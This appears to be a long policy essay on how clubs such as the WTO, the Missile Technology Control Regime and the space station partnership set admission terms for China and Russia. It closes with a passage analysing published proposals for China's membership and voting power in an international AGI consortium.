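These findings fit China's experience, but they are better evidence of how much applicants had to concede than of whether a country would agree to do so. An applicant with an attractive market and a good alternative to membership might have refused. The study also covers only countries that joined, so it omits applicants that found the terms unacceptable. Countries that accepted demanding terms may have gained more, since Allee and Scalera (2012) argue in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations* that countries benefit most from membership when they have had to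 change most to get it.

Davis and Wilf (2017) argue in *Joining the Club* that political ties matter more than the expected gains from trade in determining who joins GATT or the WTO. Members can use the loose entry rules to recruit countries they want as friends. That helps explain why China got a warm reception in 1986, when it was a useful counterweight to the Soviet Union, and a much colder one a few years later.

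### The human-rights condition of 1993–94

While China was negotiating entry, the United States tried a different condition on its own. China had to have its "most-favoured-nation" (MFN) status renewed every year to keep the ordinary tariffs that the United States charges almost every country. Without that status, Chinese goods would have faced tariffs dating from 1930, which were often several times higher.

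In May 1993 Clinton (1993), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, renewed the status for a year and promised "resolute insistence upon significant progress on human rights in China". The White House's *Executive Order 12850* set out what that meant. Renewal in 1994 had to promote freedom of emigration, and China had to comply with an existing agreement on goods made by prisoners. The secretary of state also had to judge whether China had made "overall, significant progress" on five other matters:

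- steps towards adhering to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights
- the release of people imprisoned for peacefully expressing political or religious beliefs
- humane treatment of prisoners, for example by letting international organisations into prisons
- protection of Tibet's religion and culture
- an end to the jamming of foreign broadcasts

China did some of this. It resolved the outstanding emigration cases, agreed a procedure for inspecting prison labour, released some prominent dissidents and supplied information on Tibetan prisoners. But police detained other dissidents shortly before Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited Beijing in March 1994, which suggests that China's leaders did not take the deadline very seriously.

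In *The President's News Conference* of 26 May 1994, Clinton accepted Christopher's finding that China had not made enough progress, but renewed its trade status and ended the link with human rights. He kept the sanctions imposed after Tiananmen and banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition. The retreat also affected later threats. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status* describes the 1993 decision as a pivotal reason why trade status became less important as a tool for influencing China.

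### Why one demand worked and the other failed

The best explanation for why Clinton gave way is that his threat to withdraw China's trade status was not credible. Withdrawal would have hurt Americans at once, because China could have retaliated against American exports. By Clinton's figures, those exports were worth more than $8 billion a year and supported over 150,000 American jobs. Keeping China out of the WTO, by contrast, required members only to carry on as before, which they could do for years, as they had shown in 1994.

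Unity among the countries bargaining with China also mattered. Clinton said that no other country had agreed with the human-rights condition. If the United States had started a trade war, China could have bought its aircraft from Europe. At the WTO, the United States did much of the hardest bargaining, but no other government could admit China on its own. Any tariff cut that one member won from China also applied to the rest, so members had less reason to undercut each other.

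The third difference was how much the demands threatened the regime. Opening the telephone market threatened some ministries and companies, whereas freeing political prisoners and easing control over Tibet threatened the party's hold on power, which it had used the army to keep only five years earlier. Clinton thought China refused because a coming change of leadership made concessions harder, and because Chinese leaders were reluctant to take even a good step if it looked like obedience to the United States.

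All three differences would push the outcomes in the same direction, so two cases cannot show how much each one mattered, but the details help a little. Even a weak threat won some human rights concessions from China, though these were easy to make and mostly reversible. A stronger threat might have got more prisoners released. It probably would not have got the party to tolerate open opposition, because *C* for that demand was likely greater than any reward trade could offer. Li Peng's years as premier show that credibility was not enough for economic demands either, if the government thought *C* was too high.

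### Investing, holding up or accepting

In *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* (2016), the political scientists Kastner, Pearson and Rector offer a theory of why China supports some international arrangements and obstructs others. They think its behaviour depends less on its general attitude to the international order than on what alternatives it has in each field and whether the arrangement can work without China.

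| | Others can manage without it | Others need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Poor outside options** | Invests in the arrangement | Invests in the arrangement |
| **Good outside options** | Accepts the arrangement and lets others carry the cost | Holds up its support until it gets concessions |

A rising power with poor alternatives to an arrangement invests in it because the power would suffer if the arrangement failed. If it has good alternatives and nobody much needs its help, it can benefit from others' efforts without contributing. It can bargain hard only when it has good alternatives and the others cannot manage without its help.

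They apply the theory to changes in China's policy on North Korea's nuclear programme and on international finance. A later book on the same theory, *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018), adds Central Asia and climate negotiations. Neither work includes WTO entry as a case, but the theory fits it quite well. In 2001 China had no substitute for secure access to American and European customers, while the trading system had run for half a century without China. China therefore had strong reason to invest in the system, and making large concessions to join was a form of investment.

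The theory treats the club's need for the applicant as a separate factor, while the compliance formula includes it only through its effect on the credibility of the threat to exclude.

Outside options can be difficult to measure separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. It would be circular to infer that China had good alternatives to an arrangement because it obstructed it. Finance offers a firmer example because the alternative is visible. In 2010 governments agreed to give China more votes in the International Monetary Fund, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. In the meantime China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which many American allies joined.

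### China's record since 2001

China met most of the obligations that specified a number or a date. It cut its tariffs roughly on schedule and opened importing and exporting to all companies in July 2004, some months early. The government reports that central authorities revised or repealed more than 2,300 laws and regulations.

China's record in WTO disputes is also better than its reputation. Other members have brought roughly fifty complaints against China, nearly half of them from the United States. China settled some early and lost most of those that reached a ruling. It then usually changed the measure, though sometimes slowly and narrowly. In 2012 a WTO panel ruled against restrictions that protected China's state-backed bank card network, but American Express did not get a licence to process domestic payments until 2020. The WTO does not award damages for past harm, so a country that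 loses such a case can still gain years of protection.

The dispute over rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, shows that a ruling can make a government remove trade restrictions, but also that the government can later get round it. China taxed and limited exports of these metals. Most members remain free to tax exports, so the tax was illegal largely because of the extra promise in China's entry terms. China lost the case in 2014 and removed the quotas and taxes the next year. In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, it began requiring export licences for several rare earths on national security grounds, and so regained much of the same power over foreign buyers.

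China has a poor record on some of its written promises. It was supposed to report its subsidies regularly, but it did not report any from local governments until 2016. It said it would negotiate to join the WTO's agreement on government purchasing and applied in 2007, but it still has not joined. Foreign companies have complained for years that officials press them to hand over technology in exchange for market access. The entry terms forbid this, but pressure applied in private is hard to prove.

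### Whether China broke the bargain

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has to report to Congress every year on China's compliance with WTO rules. When it released its 2024 report, the trade representative, Katherine Tai, said that after 23 years of membership China still had a "state-directed, non-market approach" contrary to WTO norms (USTR, 2025). A separate American report on trade barriers in 2026 describes China's state-led model as aimed at global dominance, according to a summary in The Hawk's *US report casts China as systemic rival, not just trade challenge* (2026).

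The Chinese government says it has kept its promises. Its commerce ministry called the accusations in an earlier American report false and accused Washington of breaking WTO rules itself, according to Prensa Latina's *China rejects US report and reiterates commitment to WTO* (2024).

USTR's own argument partly supports a position between the two. In one annual report, USTR called China's compliance "poor" but attributed the "vast majority" of the harm to China's state-led economy rather than to its occasional breaches of existing rules. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg quotes the passage in *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*. USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), the most recent edition, still assesses "compliance with WTO rules" separately from "adoption of market-oriented principles".

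James Bacchus, an American who once chaired the WTO's appeals body, has argued that China complies reasonably well with rulings against it and that other members should bring more cases. The legal scholar Mark Wu argued in 2016 that WTO rules can handle many of China's individual practices but were not designed for an economy in which the Communist Party, the banks and the largest companies are so closely tied.

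The drafters had anticipated part of the problem. China's entry terms let members challenge subsidies that go mainly to state-owned companies. But in 2011 the WTO's appeals body ruled that a company does not count as a "public body" simply because the state owns it, which made cheap inputs from state-owned suppliers harder to challenge. The entry terms also require China to let the market set most prices, but not to privatise anything or give up industrial planning.

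Many Western politicians expected more than China had promised. Clinton called China's entry the best opportunity for positive change there since the 1970s, and supporters hoped that trade would make the country more liberal. On balance, China kept most of its specific commitments, evaded some of the vaguer ones, and disappointed hopes that nobody had made conditions of entry. A club that wants a certain outcome from a powerful applicant has to include it in the terms, and the applicant may still refuse.

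Britain reopened its entry terms once it was inside the EEC. China has had less need to, because as a member it can help block new subsidy rules, which normally require consensus. The old rules are also becoming harder to enforce, though more because of the United States than China. The United States blocked appointments to the appeals body until it stopped working in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can now file an appeal that no judges are there to hear. *The World Trade Organization at a Crossroads* points out that members therefore have little incentive to bring disputes. In January 2026 a panel upheld a Chinese complaint about American tax credits for clean energy, and USTR (2026) responded that WTO rules are inadequate for dealing with excess industrial capacity.

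### China's weight then and now

When China joined the WTO, it was already a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and it had more people than any other country. Its economy was much smaller than it is now.

| | 2001 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank among the world's economies, at market exchange rates | 6th | 2nd |
| Share of world output | about 4% | about 17% |
| Output compared with that of the United States | about 13% | just over 60% |
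| Share of world goods exports | about 4% | about 15% |
| Share of China's goods exports sold directly to the United States | about 20% | about 11% |

American exporters also have more at stake. The $8 billion of annual exports that helped make Clinton's threat unconvincing had grown to $106.3 billion by 2025, according to The Hawk. Prices have risen far less than that since 1993.

China therefore made concessions to enter when it was large but not yet a peer in trade. It could not have replaced the American and European markets, and members could leave it outside without much harm to themselves. It still could not easily replace all those markets today, but losing one would hurt it less, and excluding it would hurt the other members far more. In Kastner and colleagues' terms, it has moved towards the position in which a state holds up an arrangement to win concessions. The same entry terms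 would be much harder to get from China now, even if its leaders were as keen on reform as Zhu was.

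## Conditions on large powers in space and missile technology

The WTO could offer China access to foreign customers, which no country can produce for itself. A technology club offers know-how, equipment or a place in a joint project, and a capable outsider may be able to develop the technology alone. The club's benefits are also hard to withdraw, because a country that breaks the rules keeps what its engineers have learned, even if it would lose access to markets under a trade agreement. An AI consortium would face both difficulties, so US bargains with Russia and China over rockets, satellites and reactors are a closer guide to it than trade is.

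### The Indian rocket contract

In early 1993 Russia had the world's only working space station, Mir, and was planning a second. The United States had been designing its own station, Freedom, since 1984 and had launched none of it. Russia was a peer in this field but nearly broke. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar 2001) describes how state orders had collapsed and Russian missile and space companies were searching desperately for foreign customers, including in Iran and Iraq.

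The dispute arose because Glavkosmos, a Russian space trading company, had agreed to supply India's space agency with engines that burn liquid hydrogen, plus the technology and training to make more. The Los Angeles Times article *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993) put the contract at about $350 million. An official told the paper that each engine might sell for only $2 million or $3 million without the technology, so nearly all the money was for the technology and training.

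American officials said the sale broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement that seven Western governments announced in 1987. Its members agree to refuse most exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and of the technology to make them. Russia was not a member. Both Russia and India said the engines were for launching satellites. According to India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face*, Indian scientists pointed out that no country had ever used a hydrogen engine in a ballistic missile, because fuelling takes too long. The United States nevertheless imposed sanctions on both space organisations in 1992.

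When Clinton met Yeltsin in April 1993, he could offer to merge the two countries' space station plans. Yeltsin reportedly suggested that Russia might cancel the Indian contract if Washington made up the lost revenue. The Americans answered that a place in the station and access to the satellite-launch market were reward enough. In June Chernomyrdin postponed a trip to Washington after the Americans made clear that there would be no progress until Russia settled the matter. They also threatened sanctions that would have shut Russia out of the launch market, and set a deadline of 15 July. That day Russia agreed to follow the MTCR's rules and to sell India finished engines but not the means to make them.

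The threat was believable because the United States could build the station without Russia. The redesigned station that Clinton had approved in June used little Russian hardware. But he also had reasons to want Russia in the project. The House of Representatives had just voted only 216 to 215 to continue it, and a year later, with Russia as a partner, the margin was more than a hundred votes.

### What Russia got in return

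In September 1993 the United States agreed to pay Russia $400 million for services such as shuttle visits to Mir. The Clinton administration had declined to compensate Russia for the Indian contract, but the sum was about what the contract could have been worth, according to *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station* (Squassoni and Smith 2005).

The launch market was probably the larger incentive, because Russia was short of money and customers but already had most of the technology. Most commercial satellites were American or contained American parts, so Washington could keep them off Russian rockets by refusing export licences. Mizin (1998), in *Russia's Missile Industry and U.S. Nonproliferation Options*, writes that the 1993 agreement allowed nine launches into high orbit and that a 1996 revision raised the limit to between 16 and 20. The head of the Russian Space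 Agency, Yuri Koptev, said that Russian companies earned $700–800 million from launches in 1997, about twice the value of the Indian contract.

Russia also got a full seat. The United States worked out the arrangement with Moscow largely on its own, and its European, Canadian and Japanese partners then issued the formal invitation in December. Leon Fuerth, an adviser to Vice President Al Gore who helped design the policy, called it a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble". This fits the view that Russia accepts outside rules more readily when it gets an equal seat, although a government so short of cash might have signed anyway. Russian opponents of the deal did not consider it equal. The chairman of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov, said that scrapping the contract would be "a national disgrace", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation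 of Rocket Deal*.

### How far Russia kept to the terms

The demand about India was narrow, and Russia mostly met it. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reported that an Indian minister told parliament Russia would sell seven engines without the technology. But Glavkosmos had said in July 1993 that about 80 per cent of the technology had already gone to India, and Indian scientists said they had the drawings. An American diplomat replied that India could not complete the engines without the rest. India did not successfully fly one of its own until January 2014, so the missing part may have mattered a lot.

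Russia was worse at keeping its broader promise to stop spreading missile technology. According to Iran Watch, the United States caught Russia helping Brazil with a space rocket in 1995, but waived the sanctions and backed Russia's membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Russia became a full member that August. About a year later, reports emerged that Russian institutes were helping Iran build ballistic missiles.

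Speier, Gallucci and colleagues, in *Iran-Russia Missile Cooperation*, describe how the United States pressed Russia to stop its missile cooperation with Iran. From the summer of 1997 the two governments worked through a list of about a dozen cases, and for a year the list got shorter. In January 1998 Russia adopted a decree that let it block exports based on their end user and intended use, even if the goods were on no control list. Progress then stopped. Russia announced investigations of nine organisations but prosecuted nobody, and in the summer of 1998 Iran tested a missile with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres.

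The companies with the most to lose seem to have behaved best. Mizin, who worked at the Russian foreign ministry, thought the danger came mainly from a small group of "pariah" firms, mostly subcontractors far from Moscow with almost no foreign partners. Large companies such as Energia and Khrunichev had replaced lost military orders with Western contracts. In December 2000, Logsdon and Millar asked ten specialists what the cooperation had achieved. Nearly all thought it had a significant effect inside the space industry, but most thought it had done much less to change Russian policy as a whole.

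This is weaker evidence that the contracts worked than it appears, since the companies that won them were also the strongest and needed Iranian money least. The space sector was also not fully compliant. In 1999 James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House Science Committee, cited reports that organisations under the Russian Space Agency were breaking the MTCR's rules.

### When the United States came to need Russia

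By March 2000, NASA had paid Russia about $800 million for work on the International Space Station. That month Congress banned further payments unless the president found that Russia was making a sustained effort to keep missile and weapons technology from Iran, and that no organisation under the Russian space agency had transferred any to Iran for a year. No president made that finding. Russia tightened its export laws, which American officials attributed partly to cooperation with the United States, but the CIA reported that Russian companies were still supplying Iran's missile programme in 2003.

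The ban became hard to sustain after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003. The next year President George W. Bush decided to retire the shuttles in 2010, years before their replacement would be ready. Russia's Soyuz was the only other craft that could carry astronauts to the station, and Russia's obligation to provide free seats for Americans was due to end in April 2006. Congress lifted the ban on station purchases in November 2005, although Russia had not met the condition, and later extended the exemption (Congressional Research Service 2008). American astronauts relied entirely on Soyuz from 2011 to 2020, and the price of a seat rose to about $90 million.

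Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned in its 1995 report *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* that the International Space Station could not be finished without the Russian parts, and that the United States had little ability to make up for them if Russia failed to deliver. The United States could stop its payments to Russia, at least for a while, but it could not realistically remove Russia from a station that needed Russian modules to work. The partners kept flying together even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

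### China's export promises

The United States also used satellite licences as leverage over China. Chinese rockets were cheap, and a January 1995 agreement let China launch 15 American-built satellites into high orbit by the end of 2001, according to Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* China also wanted American nuclear technology. The two governments had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress barred exports under it until the president certified that China was meeting conditions on the spread of nuclear weapons.

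*China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) and *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* (Center for Nonproliferation Studies) record most of the promises that followed.

| Date | American pressure or offer | China's promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991–94 | Two rounds of sanctions over missile sales to Pakistan, each lifted after little more than a year | To abide by the MTCR's terms without joining |
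| May 1996 | A freeze on some export loans after a Chinese firm sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium | No help for nuclear plants that are closed to international inspectors |
| October 1997 | An offer to bring the 1985 nuclear agreement into force | No new nuclear cooperation with Iran |
| November 2000 | Satellite licences, and a waiver of sanctions for past missile sales | No help for missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons, and a published list of controlled goods |

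The demands on China were mostly narrow. They hurt some Chinese companies and some of China's friends abroad a good deal, but none threatened the Communist Party's hold on power.

The November 2000 bargain was the most explicit. According to Medeiros (2001), talks had broken down after the Belgrade embassy bombing and resumed in July 2000. On 21 November the Chinese foreign ministry issued its pledge, which did not mention the MTCR but used its limits of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres. Less than an hour later, the State Department announced that it would resume processing licences for launches on Chinese rockets and would not punish China for past missile sales to Pakistan and Iran.

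The November 2000 arrangement lasted less than a year. In September 2001 the United States imposed sanctions over a Chinese firm's missile exports to Pakistan, which blocked satellite licences again. The two sides also disagreed about contracts that Chinese firms had signed before November 2000, which Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted China to address (*Arms Control Today*, 2001). China published its list of controlled goods in August 2002, nearly two years after promising to do so "at an early date" (Gordon, *China Issues Missile Export Controls*, 2002). By October 2003 satellite exports were still banned, and China had launched no commercial satellites since 2000 (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

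Licences are easy to withdraw because the government grants them launch by launch. But withdrawing them may have weakened the American promise. China had issued the controls and got no launches in return, while Washington could say that China had broken the pledge first. China also gained an alternative to American satellites when a European manufacturer began building satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005.

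China had also received some benefits that the United States could not take back by refusing the next licence. After three failed launches in the 1990s, two American companies, Hughes and Loral, gave Chinese engineers information about rocket design without the required licences. A congressional committee concluded in 1999 that such information would probably reach China's missile programme.

### How much American pressure mattered

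Evan Medeiros has made the fullest case that the pressure worked. His book *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) follows Chinese policy from the early 1980s, when China criticised export controls and supplied several nuclear programmes. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, the book argues that American diplomacy played "a significant and enduring role" in persuading China that proliferation was dangerous and in changing its behaviour. *From Renegade to Defender and Beyond?* (Hachigian 2010) quotes him as saying that rewards and sanctions "repeatedly led China to expand its commitments and comply with them".

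The dates in the table support him on the commitments, which China usually made when the United States was offering something specific or threatening to take it away. But Hachigian herself gives more weight to China's own interests. China wanted a stable neighbourhood while it developed its economy, and to look harmless to countries worried about its rise. It might therefore have ended much of this trade anyway, though probably later and with vaguer promises.

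Pressure seems to have curbed China's nuclear exports more than its missile exports. By 2010 China exported far fewer nuclear-related goods, and most of them also had civilian uses. But the CIA reported that Chinese firms gave Pakistan more help with missiles in the first half of 1999 than before, after years of pledges. By Zaborsky's count, Washington had sanctioned China ten times by 2004. He thinks the sanctions had little effect because most of the sanctioned companies did no business with Americans and so had little to lose, much like Russia's "pariah" firms.

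The control list of 2002 is harder to interpret. China issued it while satellite licences were frozen, so it was not responding to a reward it was already receiving. It may have hoped to regain the licences, or to improve relations before Jiang Zemin visited Bush in Texas that October. By then some Chinese officials may also have wanted controls for their own sake, which would fit Medeiros's argument that American diplomacy changed their beliefs as well as their incentives.

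### Why one group admitted China and the other did not

According to Kerr and Boese's *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*, China applied on 26 January 2004 to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members restrict nuclear exports, and on 10 February began talks with the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), its counterpart for missile exports.

The NSG approved China's membership that May. China was already a recognized nuclear-weapon state under the main non-proliferation treaty, and its record on nuclear exports had improved. It also planned to spend up to $35 billion on 30 reactors within a decade, and American officials said openly that nuclear trade would depend on China's export record and NSG membership. In December 2006 China chose the American company Westinghouse to build four reactors, in a deal that included the technology. Chinese engineers later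 based a larger reactor of their own on the design, so this benefit could not be withdrawn either.

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) without giving up its main nuclear customer. NSG members are not supposed to sell reactors to countries such as Pakistan that do not open all their nuclear plants to inspectors. Arms Control Today reported that China signed a contract on 4 May, three weeks before its admission, to supply Pakistan with a reactor, and went ahead with it. China later built more reactors there, arguing that the earlier cooperation covered them. Because the NSG decides by consensus, China also gained a veto, which it has used since 2016 to keep India out.

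The 34 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) met in Seoul in October 2004 and could not agree to admit China, because some doubted that it would meet their standards on export controls and behaviour, according to Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004). The United States had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies in the weeks before. Members avoided the question at their 2005 meeting, SpaceNews reported, and China has never joined.

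Russia joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995 despite a recent violation, when the United States badly wanted it as a partner in space. Members then had to deal with Russian exports to Iran, an experience that may have made them stricter with China. In the parallel debate over China's membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), Henry Hyde, chairman of the House International Relations Committee, cited the difficulties Russia had caused in the NSG when he asked how China might hinder the group.

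China lost little by staying out of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It had already promised to follow most of the rules, and membership did not guarantee access to anyone's technology. Zaborsky cites Brazil, which joined hoping for help with its space rockets, but the United States pressed it to curb them instead. The MTCR had hardly anything scarce to offer, so refusing China membership gave its members little leverage.

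### China's own space station

China put its first astronaut into orbit in October 2003. The next year, Zaborsky suggested that the United States could offer China a role in the International Space Station in return for better behaviour on missile exports. The United States never made that offer. American officials said China's technology was not mature, but Zaborsky thought the real reason was fear that China would use what it learned for military purposes. In October 2007, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology expressed interest in taking part in the station, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2025).

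In 2011 Congress turned the exclusion into law. Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added a spending-bill clause that bars the agency from working bilaterally with China unless it can show, among other things, that the work carries no risk of transferring technology. Congress has renewed the clause every year since, according to the House Science Committee. Like de Gaulle's vetoes of Britain, this was exclusion without conditionality, because China had no list of reforms that would have earned it a place.

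China launched the first module of its own station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and finished assembling it the next year. Responsible Statecraft's *Can the US start cooperating with China — in space?* (2021) attributes China's decision to build alone "almost entirely" to American efforts to shut it out. The legal scholar Alvin Hung takes up the same question in an article, *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?*

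Wolf's clause cannot have caused China's decision to build its own space station, although the earlier refusals might have influenced it. In September 1992, more than a year before Russia joined the international space station, China's leaders approved a crewed space programme that was to end with a space station. They approved the detailed plan for Tiangong in September 2010, several months before the clause became law.

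China would probably have built its own station even if the partners had invited it to join theirs in 2004, though perhaps later or on a smaller scale. Its early plan does not prove this, because Russia had a plan as well, and when it joined the partnership it turned the core of its intended second station into a module of the shared one. China might have done the same if invited. But Russia merged its programme largely because it could not pay for a station alone, and China's budget was growing quickly. The House Science Committee also describes self-reliance as a principle throughout Chinese planning documents, and American non-cooperation as a further incentive.

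China also got help from Russia, which was by then a partner in the International Space Station. One of Logsdon and Millar's specialists called China's Shenzhou spacecraft "clearly an upgrade" of Russia's Soyuz. A club can keep its technology from an outsider only if every member with the technology refuses to sell it.

Tiangong has about a quarter of the mass of the International Space Station and usually carries three people, but it is good enough for China's purposes. In November 2025 debris damaged a spacecraft that three of its astronauts were due to fly home in. They returned in the next crew's craft, and China sent up an uncrewed replacement less than two weeks later, according to The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years*. Until it arrived, the crew still aboard had no safe way home, a risk that a second country's spacecraft might have reduced. A place in the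 international station would still be worth something to China, but far less than in 2007, when it had no station of its own.

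## Three proposals for China's place in an AI consortium

No government has offered China a place in an international AI project, but people outside government have drafted terms for its membership. Forethought's plan, by the philosopher William MacAskill, has the United States and its allies found the project and leaves room for China to buy in. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to secure a lead and then admit countries that accept their standards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China found the consortium together. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would plausibly lead to human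 extinction if built soon.

### An American-led club that China could join later

MacAskill modelled his plan on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States founded it with a few allies in 1964, held most of the shares at first, and let other countries buy in. China joined in 1977. The Soviet Union, which already had its own communications satellites, set up a rival network in 1971 instead of joining.

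The AI project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and advanced chipmaking depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The founders would invite other countries and large companies to buy shares. China is not among the founders because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to include it.

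He also leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, because he thinks this makes China more likely to join. Taiwan could apply later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the WTO. Excluding Taiwan at the start is a large concession to a country that has not applied, since it denies the project's most important supplier a founder's rights.

Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations (individual calculations) unless the project approved. They would also let the project check that they were not giving their models the ability to automate much of AI research. The project would hire one or more companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

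The plan divides countries that do not join into two groups:

- **Countries in good standing** have verifiably kept below the limit and have not attacked members, online or otherwise. They can buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products. They also get a share of the profits and a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty.
- **All other countries** lose every kind of AI-related trade.

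The limit would let China train a model with 250 times the compute of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, and remain in good standing. By Scher and colleagues' figures, R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. But the project can change the limit, and MacAskill's draft treaty does not list this among the decisions that need more than a simple majority. The United States would hold a simple majority by itself, so China would in effect be agreeing to whatever limit the United States later preferred.

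### Counting the votes

Governments vote in proportion to their shares. The United States gets 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders get 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent goes free to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population, which would give China a little under 1 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale in stages, and companies can buy some of it but cannot vote.

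Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what basic principles it follows, when to release a model, which countries are in good standing, and whether to change the treaty. The table assumes that governments have bought all the shares for sale and that the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes.

| Voting against a major decision | Share of votes | Enough to block it? |
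| --- | --- | --- |
| China, after buying 10% | about 11% | No |
| China, after buying all 23% | about 24% | No |
| Every country except the nine founders | 33% | No |
| Every country except the founders, plus one smaller founder | about 35% | Yes |
| The United States | 52% | Yes |

The founders together have 67 per cent of the vote, just over two-thirds. All the other members voting together would fall a third of a percentage point short of a blocking share. China would therefore always need at least one founder's support to block a decision, and in practice it would need the support of many other countries as well.

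The American position may be stronger than these figures suggest. The draft treaty does not say whether unsold or company-held shares count towards the total. If they do not, the United States alone has two-thirds of the votes until governments have bought more than one percentage point of the 23. MacAskill's main text guards against this by also requiring six of the nine founders to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty omits that rule.

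The consortium would be easier to join than the European Union, where a single government can keep an applicant out. The plan requires a two-thirds vote to exclude a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules. Once the shares are sold, the United States could not exclude China without support from nearly all the other founders or from some of the later members. So *p* in the formula looks fairly high, at least on paper.

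### What China would gain by joining

If China has already decided to respect the limit, it is in good standing and can use the project's models and trade in AI products without joining. Membership adds votes, profits in proportion to its investment, and the right to buy advanced chips. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a tenth share in a project that size would cost China about $100 billion. China might well pay that just for the right to buy the chips.

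The harder decision is whether to accept the limit in the first place. Nearly all of *C* is the loss from giving up an independent frontier programme, which China would have to do just to be in good standing. It would then depend on models that the United States largely controls.

China would also have less protection than the founders if the United States took over the project, though it probably has more reason to fear a takeover than any of them. Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. MacAskill proposes the switches and the encryption specifically to guard against the United States, but China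 would have neither a switch nor a part of the model.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes the offer look even worse from Beijing. It argues that the first project to build AGI could gain enough of an advantage to become, in effect, a world government. Forethought is therefore reluctant to give authoritarian states such as China much formal power in the project.

The terms might not last, either, because the draft is an interim treaty that expires five years after the arrival of AGI, or in 2045 if that is sooner. The founders could also amend it before then without China's agreement. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) states openly that limiting other countries' influence to a small number of decisions makes the plan more acceptable to Washington. Forethought published the work as unfinished and does not currently plan to develop it further.

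### Buying shares instead of applying

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model with almost no admission decision. One or more ordinary companies would build AGI, and anyone in the world could buy shares. Bostrom would encourage even rival governments to invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country.

The conditions apply only to votes. In Bostrom's example, a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone can buy class A, but the company might sell classes B and C only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If one share in a hundred were class C and the rest class A, a country that owned 20 per cent of the company, all in class A, would have less than 2 per cent of the votes. China could take a large part of the profits without accepting any conditions, or accept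 the framework and get more influence.

China would not have to stop its own research, and Bostrom expects that it might continue it. Even if the company treated its shareholders well, the US government could still forbid it to sell its best systems abroad. Bostrom thinks a financial stake might make rivals' own projects somewhat smaller or less urgent. The stake might even lead them to rely on the shared project if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

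The 2023 proposals for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) are meant to leave China no alternative to compliance, whereas Forethought's plan leaves it a bad one. According to *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), the consortium would be the only institution allowed to train models above a set amount of compute, and a global moratorium would make such training illegal everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) likewise describes it as the world's only AGI project. The ban would therefore apply to China whether or not it joined, but it would remove China's outside option only if somebody could enforce it on a nuclear power.

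### Democracies build a lead, then set terms

Amodei first set out his version in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about AI's potential benefits. In it, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply, keep it from adversaries and use AI to become militarily dominant. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its opponents found it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Two months later, in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) also urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI.

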